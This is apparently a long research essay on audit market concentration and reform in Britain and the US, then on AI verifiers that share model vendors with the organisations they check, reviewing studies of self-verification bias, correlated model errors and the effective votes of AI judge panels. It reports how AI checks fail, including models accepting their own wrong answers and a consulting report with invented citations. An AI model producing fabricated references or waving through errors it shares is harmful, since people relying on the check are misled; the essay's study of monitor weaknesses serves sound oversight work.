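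The worry is that this relaxes supervision of the firms with the worst inspection grades. The FRC reasons that a small firm cannot easily rebuild its systems while going through the same inspection process as the Big Four. Hannes Verwey, a partner at PKF Littlejohn, told Crump that a firm expanding into PIE audits has to upgrade its technology, audit methods and risk management as well as hire auditors. The trade-off seems reasonable if the firms take on few difficult clients in the meantime, but it is too early to know whether their audits will improve.

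Scalebox can help a firm become good enough to audit a large company, but the company's audit committee still has to consider hiring it. The Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the regulator set minimum standards for audit committees, including a requirement to consider challengers' bids fairly, and have the power to reprimand committees that fell short. The FRC published a minimum standard in 2023 but lacks the recommended enforcement powers.

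The authority also left the regulator to consider more direct help for challengers, such as a fund to pay for their bids, access to the Big Four's audit technology and a six-month limit on partners' notice periods.

### Britain drops its audit reform bill

Many of these proposals needed legislation. In *CMA’s final report for statutory audit market study*, a letter to the business secretary, Tyrie (2019) described the authority's recommendations as "designed to enable you to act without delay". By then the government had agreed to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA), which was the central proposal of a 2018 review by Sir John Kingman.

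In 2024 the Labour government promised a draft audit reform bill, but a year later it postponed publication because Parliament had too much other legislation to consider, according to Linklaters' *ARGA delayed again*. Ministers announced a further delay in early January 2026. About two weeks later they abandoned the bill, according to Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026).

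In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, the business minister McDougall (2026) gave three reasons for not consulting on the reforms. The government's priority was to promote growth and reduce administrative burdens, and some of the measures would have raised companies' costs. He wrote that major reform was also less pressing because audits and their regulation had improved considerably since Carillion's collapse. The third reason was limited parliamentary time. He still intended to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when time allowed.

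Investors' groups criticised the decision to scrap the Audit Reform Bill. Pensions UK called it disappointing, according to Pensions Expert, and the head of UKSIF, a sustainable investment association, called it a huge missed opportunity (Whitbread, 2026, *Scrapping the Audit Reform Bill a "missed opportunity"*). The accountants' professional body ICAEW (2026) was also disappointed, but agreed that audit quality and the firms' governance had vastly improved.

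The most detailed criticism came from Matthew Gill, in *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Gill noted that ministers had recently defended the new regulator as a way to promote growth by making investors more confident in companies' accounts. He thought the government could find the time if it wanted to, since it had found time to create a football regulator. He accepted that the FRC had improved, but argued that it could not give itself new legal powers. It relies on voluntary contributions for nearly 40% of its income, and it can punish company directors only if they are accountants.

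Gill's point about powers applies especially to competition. Better inspection grades make reform of audit quality less urgent, but they do not give a company more firms to choose from. In December 2025 the FRC confirmed that it still had no specific competition powers. It can encourage companies to plan their tenders early and avoid buying consulting from every potential auditor, but it cannot require joint audits or cap market shares.

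Parliament has also not acted on the Competition and Markets Authority's main proposal for handling the collapse of a Big Four firm. The authority wanted the regulator to be able to step in when a firm was failing and stop most of its clients from moving to the other three. The clients could go to a challenger or a newly created firm, or stay while new managers tried to rescue the failing firm. An intervention might frighten clients away, so the authority suggested that the regulator work discreetly at first. Without such a power, a British collapse could end much as Andersen's did, with most clients going to the remaining large firms.

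### The American record

After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a new American audit regulator, restricted auditors' consulting for their clients and made audit partners rotate. Congress also asked its investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study concentration. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) described the market for large audits as an oligopoly. The Big Four audited over 78% of American public companies, which together made 99% of all public companies' sales. GAO thought the four might be able to exercise market power but found no evidence that competition had yet suffered.

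GAO looked at the market again five years later and concluded in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that continued concentration "does not call for immediate action". As part of this work, it surveyed the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. PLANSPONSOR's *No Action Needed for Public Co. Audit Market Dominance* (2008) reports that 82% of those surveyed thought they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, and about 60% thought competition was insufficient. But GAO found no significant harm from concentration and no clear agreement on how to reduce it.

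That position was defensible, because most studies of audit quality published since then have not found that concentration makes audits worse. But it does not address the risk of another collapse.

The Big Four still collect nearly all the audit fees from the largest companies in both countries. Compulsory tenders and rotation therefore seem to have done little to reduce concentration at the top of the British market, although they changed how long companies keep their auditors.

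### Changing who chooses or pays

All these measures leave the audited company choosing its auditor and paying the bill. Two more radical proposals would change that.

#### A public body appoints the auditor

A regulator or other public body could choose each company's auditor, perhaps with a shareholder vote to confirm the choice. The auditor would then have less to gain from pleasing managers, because managers could not reward it with reappointment.

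The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. They made these changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in honesty came from taking away the plants' choice. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than auditing a bank, and random assignment would work badly if only two firms could do the job.

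Kingman considered having a public body appoint British companies' auditors but did not recommend it as a general rule, because shareholder groups overwhelmingly opposed it. He suggested that the regulator might appoint auditors only in a few circumstances. The Competition and Markets Authority thought the idea worth keeping in mind for the long term, but noted that blanket appointment by an independent body would conflict with EU law. Britain has since left the EU and could change its own rules, so the shareholders' opposition is now the bigger obstacle. They would give up their formal right to choose the auditor. A public body might choose a worse one, and the government would share the blame if a company failed after a bad audit.

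Public appointment also does not create more auditors. A national body already chooses the auditors of most English councils, yet by 2023 hundreds of council audits were overdue, partly because few firms wanted the work. A public body could give challenger firms more large audits than companies do, but their limited experience and conflicts of interest would still restrict its choices.

#### An insurer hires the auditor

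Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed financial statement insurance in 2002, after Enron's collapse. A company would buy insurance that compensated shareholders for losses caused by misstatements in its accounts. The insurer would first assess the risk and offer an amount of cover at a given premium, and the company would publish both. The insurer would then hire and pay the auditor. If the auditor found serious problems, the insurer could refuse the cover or change its terms.

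This would give whoever hires the auditor a direct reason to pay for careful work. Suppose the policy covers losses of £500 million, and a more thorough audit would cut the probability of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is £5 million (1% of £500 million), so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much more for the better audit. The premium would also help investors judge a company's accounts, because a company with unreliable accounts would have to pay more or accept less cover.

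The insurer would not be perfectly independent, however. It gains if the auditor prevents a misstatement, but it may also gain if a misstatement already in the published accounts stays hidden, because an auditor who discovers last year's error could cost it hundreds of millions of pounds. Ronen's scheme might therefore need a separate rule on who investigates past accounts.

No country seems to have adopted the scheme widely, probably for several reasons. Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars, more than most insurers would want to risk on one company. Managers have little reason to volunteer when a high premium could publicly signal that their accounts are risky, and the first companies to join would pay premiums that their competitors avoided. The law would probably have to change too, since British shareholders formally appoint the auditor and American audit committees are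 responsible for hiring it. Insurers would also choose from the same few firms, and a large insurer may itself be an audit or consulting client of all the Big Four.

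## How often would a verifier share a model vendor with the organisation it checks?

Regulators have tried to make auditors more independent of the managers they check. But an auditor with no ties to those managers may still use the same AI model as its client's finance department. How often that happens depends mainly on how many companies supply foundation models and how many of those suppliers a typical organisation uses.

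The available figures come from ordinary businesses, because organisations run largely by AI are still rare. Ramp, an American corporate card provider, can see what its customers spend on AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that businesses' AI use, like their card spending, is stable through the working week and falls sharply at the weekend. Unsupervised agents would have no reason to stop then, so people probably still direct most of the work. An organisation run by AI might choose its vendors differently.

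### Who supplies the models

Ramp also has the most recent count of the vendors' business customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses, and any payment for an AI product during the month counts (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A company with one subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends millions, even though Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Card payment data also leave out many big contracts. An earlier edition put Google at 1%, which SaaStr's *OpenAI vs Anthropic* called a severe understatement.

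Two venture capital firms have estimated shares of spending instead. *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* (Bowling, 2026) reports Menlo Ventures' estimate that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent in 2025 on API access, which lets them build a vendor's models into their own software. OpenAI received 27% and Google 21%. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and found OpenAI in the lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that OpenAI had about 56% of these companies' spending on models, and that the executives expected it to have 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each.

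Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and each firm found that the company it had invested in was ahead. This may be because they looked at different groups of companies, but it is a good reason not to rely on either estimate alone.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a different split again, with ChatGPT at about 79% of the market, Google's Gemini at 12% and Claude, Anthropic's model, at under 1%. These shares seem to reflect how many people use each product, many of them at home, so they are weak evidence of which model a finance department uses.

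| Estimate | What it counts | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Business spending on API access | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 0.28–0.29 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, forecast for 2026 | Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 0.35–0.36 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | Apparently users | OpenAI 79%, Google 12% | 0.64–0.65 |

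The ranges allow for different ways of dividing the remaining share among smaller vendors. Ramp's percentages can't be used to calculate an HHI, because a business that pays two vendors is counted under both. On either spending estimate, the market for models is somewhat more concentrated than the market for FTSE 350 audits, which has a fee-based HHI of about 0.24.

The leaders change much faster than in auditing, though. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI had half of the market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026 alone. But the market has not become much less concentrated. Menlo's shares for 2023 give an HHI of at least 0.27, about the same as in 2025.

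Log-in data suggest that Microsoft is important too. Okta, which manages employees' access to software at more than 20,000 organisations, found that in June 2026 Anthropic had fewer than half as many business accounts as Microsoft 365 and fewer than a tenth as many monthly users. Microsoft 365 is office software with AI added, so an account does not prove that anyone used the AI, and does not identify the model. Okta's figures also leave out companies that reach models through a cloud platform, as some of the Big Four do.

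### Why there are so few vendors

Most of the cost of a foundation model comes before the first sale. A developer needs a great deal of computing power, large amounts of data and researchers who are hard to hire, however many customers it ends up with. A vendor with many customers can therefore spread this cost across them, so that each one accounts for only a small part of it. When the Competition and Markets Authority first reviewed the market in 2023, it named computing power, data, expertise and capital as the main things a developer needs.

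Cloud companies can supply developers with both computing power and capital. In 2024 the authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. US Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that cloud companies investing in OpenAI and Anthropic had required them to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. Both studies help to explain why the leading developers have such large partners, though the market has changed a lot since then.

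New vendors can still enter the market if they have enough computing power. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could become the third big supplier to businesses, partly because of its "immense compute advantage". The average price that Ramp's customers pay per unit of text processed fell by 21% in a month, which makes it harder for a small developer without that advantage to recover the cost of training.

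Open-weight models complicate the count because spending data understate their use. Their developers publish the trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying the developer. In 2025 Menlo found that these models were losing ground at large American companies, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Accounting Today's *EY leverages AI for audit* (2026) reported that some companies hope to save money by using them for routine work and keeping the expensive models for difficult problems. A lot of bookkeeping is routine, so open-weight models might make up a larger share of AI use in company accounting than of total AI spending.

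Open-weight models add less variety than they seem to. If a reporter and its verifier both download the same model, they share its weaknesses, even though neither pays the developer. Other companies can also adapt a published model and sell it under a new name, so two products from unrelated vendors could be versions of the same model.

### The chance of a match

Suppose four vendors have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. The reporter and the verifier each pick one vendor, independently and in proportion to market share. Both pick the largest vendor with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and adding the same calculation for the other three gives

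0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

As with audit firms, the chance that a verifier and the organisation it checks share a vendor equals the HHI. These shares are invented, but the HHI they give is close to the 0.28–0.36 implied by the two spending estimates.

However, Okta found that most organisations already used more than one vendor in June 2026, and that the proportion with a single provider had fallen by 1.2 percentage points in a month. If the reporter in the example uses the two largest vendors, a verifier that picks one vendor has a 70% chance of picking one of them, rising to 90% if the reporter uses the three largest. If both organisations use two vendors, each picking its second in proportion to the remaining market shares, they have at least one in common about 89% of the time.

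A rough calculation from real data gives almost the same answer. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) finds that 52% of the businesses that use either OpenAI or Anthropic use both. Two of these businesses picked at random share neither vendor only if one uses OpenAI alone and the other uses Anthropic alone. This is most likely when the remaining 48% split evenly between the two vendors, which gives a probability of 2 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 12%, so at least 88% of pairs would share a vendor.

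That figure overstates the problem in one respect, because two organisations can share a vendor without using it on the same work. Suppose the reporter and the verifier each send half of their work to OpenAI and half to Anthropic, at random. They share both vendors, but only about half of the entries are made and checked by models from the same vendor. So if organisations choose vendors independently, a verifier very likely shares a vendor with the organisation it checks, but the overlap might affect only a third to a half of the work.

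A company and its auditor probably don't choose vendors independently. If one model is clearly the best at reading leases, both will want it for that work. Suppose half of all pairs follow the same rankings and always choose the same vendor, while the other half choose independently, as in the first example. The chance of a match then rises from 30% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 65%.

A verifier could also reduce the chance of sharing a vendor to zero by deliberately choosing a different one. To do this, it has to know which vendors the reporter uses, and another good one has to be available. If the reporter uses the three largest vendors in the example, only the smallest is left for the verifier, and its model may be worse at the job. Large companies face a similar problem when they buy consulting from three of the Big Four and then need an auditor. An organisation may have good reasons to use many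 vendors, such as cost or protection against failures, but this leaves its verifier with fewer alternatives.

### Which vendors the Big Four use

Three of the Big Four announced large alliances with Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025) announced the first. PwC (2026) then said it would introduce Anthropic's tools in its American teams and later extend them to hundreds of thousands of staff. Five days later, Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026) promised access for all of KPMG's more than 276,000 employees.

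Some of the same firms work with OpenAI. *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents* (Crosdale, 2026) reports that PwC and OpenAI are using AI agents to automate finance work from contracts to forecasts. KPMG is an "Elite Partner", the highest level in OpenAI's partner network, and International Accounting Bulletin reports that it will place senior engineers alongside OpenAI's teams. Deloitte has used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud for at least one report for the Australian government.

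EY has tied itself most closely to Microsoft. In May 2026, EY (2026) announced that the two companies would jointly invest more than $1 billion over five years, and that EY was extending Microsoft's Copilot assistant to its more than 400,000 people. EY did not name the underlying models in the announcement. Copilot has used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025, so EY may well be using the same two vendors as its rivals.

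Employees who are given an assistant may not use it in audits. The evidence of use in audits is clearest for KPMG. Its audit platform, KPMG Clara AI, uses models from OpenAI and from Cohere, a smaller vendor, according to Microsoft. KPMG Australia's *AI Register*, a public list of the firm's AI tools, shows that the platform's chat tool runs on the standard OpenAI model available through Azure. In June 2026, KPMG's global head of audit welcomed the adoption of Copilot and Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents, in an announcement from Microsoft (2026).

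Claude is available in ChatPwC, PwC's internal assistant, according to the firm's announcement with Anthropic. PwC lists ChatPwC among its established tools in an account of AI in its audits. PwC's auditors also have a planning tool that uses the previous audit's records to update the client's risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*.

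EY has gone furthest in building AI agents into the audit itself. In April, EY (2026) announced that the agents would support 160,000 audits worldwide. The agents began with tasks like summarising documents and drafting review notes, and Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits* reports that EY expected them to start reconciling figures with outside evidence within the year. EY wants the platform to support every step of an audit by 2028.

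Regulators have not discouraged this. In March 2026 the UK's FRC published what it calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on using generative and agentic AI in audits. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) explains that the guidance is meant to support firms adopting these tools, not to respond to deficiencies in their audits.

### How a client and its auditor end up with the same model

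Suppose a retailer hires PwC to automate its finance department, and PwC installs agents based on OpenAI's models to read supplier contracts and prepare forecasts. KPMG audits the retailer. The rules on non-audit services allow PwC to do this work because it is not the auditor, and KPMG has no stake in it. But KPMG's audit platform also uses OpenAI's models, so an OpenAI model may help to check figures that came from an OpenAI model, even though nobody at the retailer or either firm chose that outcome.

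Ordinary business software can produce the same result less visibly. Ramp finds that established software companies increasingly charge for AI features, so a company can start using a foundation model through an update to its accounting software. The finance director may not know which vendor supplies the model.

Auditors may not know much more about their own tools. EY designed its system so that auditors see a single assistant and don't have to move files between tools, while software behind it coordinates the AI. Michel Porter, who leads EY's assurance analytics, told Accounting Today that with so many new models coming out, he would rely on the firm's internal processes to bring in the right ones. EY as a firm knows what it has installed, but an auditor who cannot see which model produced an answer cannot tell whether the client used the same one.

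If EY's platform used one centrally chosen model to read contracts in all 160,000 audits, a weakness in that model could affect any client with the kind of contract it misreads, whereas individual auditors tend to misread contracts in different ways and at different companies. EY tests its systems before release and has people prepare and review the work afterwards, which should catch many mistakes.

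Human review would not fully solve this problem, though. The National CIO Review's *Deloitte Accelerates Claude Expansion Amid Government Refund Controversy* describes a Deloitte report that reached the Australian government, which paid A$439,000 for it, with fake citations and references to academic work that does not exist. This was consulting work, not an audit, and we can't tell from one report how often reviewers miss such errors. But invented references are among the easier AI mistakes to check for, and a plausible misreading of a lease would be harder to spot.

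A firm can publish which model its audit tool uses, as KPMG Australia does in its register. KPMG (2025) describes another platform, KPMG Workbench, on which clients can choose the model that suits their task.

### Three kinds of overlap

Sharing a vendor matters most when the verifier and the organisation it checks use the same model, because the verifier may then repeat the organisation's mistakes. It creates little conflict of interest, because a verifier that pays OpenAI an ordinary fee does not gain when another OpenAI customer gets a clean report.

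A verifier and the organisation it checks may use different models from the same vendor. For example, a company might do its bookkeeping with a small, cheap Claude model while its auditor uses the most capable one. The vendor may have trained both on similar data with similar methods, so some of their errors could coincide, and researchers have begun to measure how many do. Customers of the same vendor will often use closely related models. Kharazian finds that four leading model lines, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, took 69.5% of businesses' spending in October 2026.

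A shared vendor can also affect independence of interest if the verifier is the vendor's business partner as well as its customer. PwC has set up a business group that sells finance operations built on Claude. If PwC audited a company whose own Claude agents kept making the same accounting mistake, reporting it might reflect badly on a product that PwC sells. Anthropic has named KPMG a preferred partner for bringing Claude into companies owned by private equity funds, and EY's venture with Microsoft has what EY calls "aligned commercial models", so both firms could face similar pressure. Using another vendor's model for the audit would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the business partnership.

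The pressure is probably weak when the vendor is only one of a client's many suppliers, but it would be much stronger if the vendor were the client. PwC has also helped Anthropic's finance office with controls and international payroll, and either kind of work could disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

The loosest overlap is between different vendors that share a cloud or an investor. KPMG's Digital Gateway, a platform for client work, includes Claude, and KPMG's audit platform uses OpenAI's models, but both platforms run on Microsoft's Azure. PwC signed a three-year agreement with Amazon's cloud business in November (PwC, 2026). If a reporter and its verifier use different models on the same cloud, they have no particular reason to misread the same lease. A cloud failure could stop both of them working at once, but everybody would notice it. A shared misreading is harder to notice because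 the reporter and verifier agree.

Shared investors mainly raise a concern about financial interests. According to RAXXO Studios, in *Anthropic Now Owns 40% Of Enterprise LLM Spend*, Google sells its own Gemini models and has committed billions to Anthropic, as has Amazon. A verifier that uses Gemini to check a company that uses Claude is still using a different developer's model, even though Google profits from both. Google's stake would matter more if the verifier were judging Claude itself, or if Google had influence over the verdict.

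## How much does a shared vendor weaken a check?

A shared vendor weakens a check only if it makes the verifier more likely to accept a wrong report. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional miss rate, P(verifier accepts | report is wrong), which is the share of wrong reports that the verifier accepts.

Suppose 10% of an organisation's reports are wrong, or 100 in every 1,000. A verifier that misses 5% of errors will accept five of those 100. If the verifier has many of the reporter's blind spots and misses 50% of errors, it will accept 50.

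Overall accuracy shows little of this difference. If both verifiers accept every correct report, the better one is right 99.5% of the time and the worse one 95% of the time. A verifier that accepted every report without reading it would be right 90% of the time.

The main experiments use exam questions, medical images and computer code instead of company reports, and many of them measure something other than the miss rate.

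### When a model checks its own answers

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Each model then judged in a fresh session whether its own answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

Some of this is leniency, so the researchers had every model judge the other models' wrong answers too, without telling it which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gap for wrong answers averaged about 18 percentage points and ranged from 6 to 36. But the models also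 accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often, so more than half of the gap may come from a general preference for their own answers.

Hiding the original answer did not help much. A model that answered the question again from scratch repeated the same mistake or a compatible one about three-quarters of the time, and got the right answer only 8% of the time.

The 71% is a poor guide to how well a large model would check invoices. The models tested are small, and in a separate comparison they accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images. The gap between results on a model's own errors and on other models' errors is more informative, but it only shows how much using the same model weakens a check, and that is the closest kind of overlap.

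In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and general knowledge. Each model checked its own solutions, solutions from its own model family and solutions from other families. Checks across families improved the results most. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Even across families, a model was more likely to accept a wrong solution that resembled its own solutions.

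Lu and colleagues, however, treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba makes both, so some of their checks "across families" stayed within one vendor. The study is therefore better evidence for using a dissimilar model than for changing vendor.

Verification helped most with maths and logic puzzles, because checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one. It helped least with factual recall, where the verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver. Bookkeeping involves both kinds of task. A shared model is probably a small problem when the verifier only has to check that a ledger adds up, and a bigger one when it has to know how an accounting standard treats an unusual lease.

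### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

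The 60% is not a miss rate. Imagine a verifier that answers each question itself and accepts the reporter's answer only if the two match. It misses an error only if it is also wrong and chooses the same wrong answer, so

P(accepts | reporter wrong) = P(verifier wrong | reporter wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

The miss rate is the 60% multiplied by the verifier's error rate on the questions the reporter got wrong. If that error rate is 10%, the miss rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. If it is 80%, the miss rate is 48%. The 60% finding is therefore compatible with a good check or a very bad one.

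Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 6.6 on the second, after the researchers allowed for other features such as the models' accuracy. This is a smaller effect than one might expect. Accuracy mattered more on the first set, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models about 5.5 points more often. The mistakes of more accurate models seem to overlap more, even though there are fewer of them.

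Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A verifier that switched from one to the other would have gained almost nothing by changing vendor.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, which is closer to what a verifier does. This method overstated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially models from the grader's own company, because the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

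### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models may fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others, as Knight and Leveson suspected of their students' programs. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and each model gets 19% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones wrong, or 10% overall. If the models share no blind spots, so that their errors are independent within each group, both are still wrong on 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 1.8% of questions. When one model is wrong, the other is therefore wrong 18% of the time, nearly twice its usual rate.

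*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this objection to the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. Adjusting for question difficulty removed much of the apparent correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method labels the question as hard, even if a person would find it easy. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only once they added other companies' models for comparison. Their results show that the size of the overlap depends heavily on how researchers define difficulty, but not that the models fail independently.

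A missed error affects someone relying on a report in the same way whether the verifier had a shared blind spot or the question was hard. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a new vendor can remove a blind spot but cannot make a hard question easier.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two causes by giving more weight to easy questions that both models got wrong. It tested 18 models from six families and used three of them as judges of the others' answers. Judges tended to over-approve answers from models whose errors overlapped with their own. The rank correlation between overlap and over-approval was about 0.51 on general exam questions and 0.45 on maths problems, on a scale from −1 to 1. Errors also overlapped among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from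 different companies.

This is an association, and the measure of over-approval also depends on how accurate each model is. Kuai and colleagues took the answers a judge approved from each model and calculated how far the share that were correct fell below the judge's average. If a judge approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from every model, 98% of its approvals are correct for a model that is right 90% of the time, but only 88% for a model that is right 60% of the time. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect weaker models rather than more lenient judging.

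Knowing about the overlap also helped little in this study. A simple majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and adjusting for overlap as well raised it to 88.2%.

### How many votes is a panel of AI judges worth?

If models from different vendors failed independently, a large panel of them would almost never be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models fail independently, using nine models from seven vendors. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct.

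The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the average correlation r between the nine judges is 0, they count as nine independent votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges at that correlation barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

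The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. In the main test, even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Almost all of this overlap is between judges from different vendors. Nine judges make 36 pairs, and only two pairs share a vendor (two OpenAI models and two Meta models). Even if both had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.60, the other 34 would average about 0.38.

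A correlation can also be converted to something closer to a miss rate. If two models are each wrong a fraction e of the time and their errors have correlation r, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is e + r(1 − e). The nine judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, so this chance is roughly 0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68 = 59%. If the same correlation held for models that are wrong only 5% of the time, the chance would be 42%, more than eight times their usual error rate. It might not hold, because correlations can differ a lot between tasks.

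The sentence test probably exaggerates the problem for a verifier checking plain facts. Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, and counted a model as wrong even when a large minority of readers agreed with it. People's errors overlap on these sentences too, and the corresponding figures for human readers are 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

If difficulty is measured by how much people disagreed, it explains little of the result. In the main test, it accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models instead, and so found that it played a much larger role. Both results can be true if some questions are hard for most AI models but not for people. If so, changing vendors would not help with those questions, but a human verifier might.

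*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen gives all three models a similar error. By this measure, the errors of three excellent forecasters would also be highly correlated.

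#### A different kind of evidence

A panel's accuracy can also improve with little change in its effective number of votes. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges decide whether pieces of code were correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running tests on the code. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the majority side. The whole gain came from cases where the judges had split four to three, since changing one vote cannot overturn a bigger majority.

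Using the tests without the judges did better still, at 87.6%. The tests had an unfair advantage, because Shu took them from the full set that defined whether the code was correct. Even so, running the code provides information that another opinion about it does not. In an audit, the equivalent might be having the bank confirm a balance directly.

### Evidence that the leading models fail differently

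*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap. Its verifiers read a long research report, or the full record of an AI agent's work on a piece of software, and decided whether it met one specific requirement. This task is closer to an auditor's job than answering exam questions is. Human annotators had already labelled all 2,458 cases.

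Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were all fairly accurate, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Peng and colleagues concluded that the errors depended more on each model's own tendencies than on how hard the requirement was to check.

How reassuring this is depends on what overlap means. It is usually the number of errors two models share, divided by the number that either made. By that definition, if two verifiers make equally many errors, an overlap of 16.1% means that each shares 28% of its errors with the other, and 20.6% means 34%. If their errors were independent, those shares would be about 7% and 13%, judging by the models' accuracy. The leading models would then fail together two to four times as often as chance predicts, but when one was wrong, another would usually be right.

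These figures are much better than the 59% for the nine judges. The models are newer, and Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to check. Their result is probably the better guide for reports that make clear factual claims.

However, they compared verifiers with each other, not with the model that had written the work, and their error counts include false alarms. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often rejected work that met the requirement, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict verifier and a lenient one will have few errors in common, but only the lenient one's errors let bad work through. A verifier's strictness may affect its miss rate as much as the choice of vendor does.

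### Long reports and deliberate deception

None of these experiments tested reports that an organisation writes over months. In a set of annual accounts, one early mistake about a contract can affect the invoices, the forecasts and the tax bill, so that all the documents agree with each other. A verifier may then take that agreement as confirmation that they are correct.

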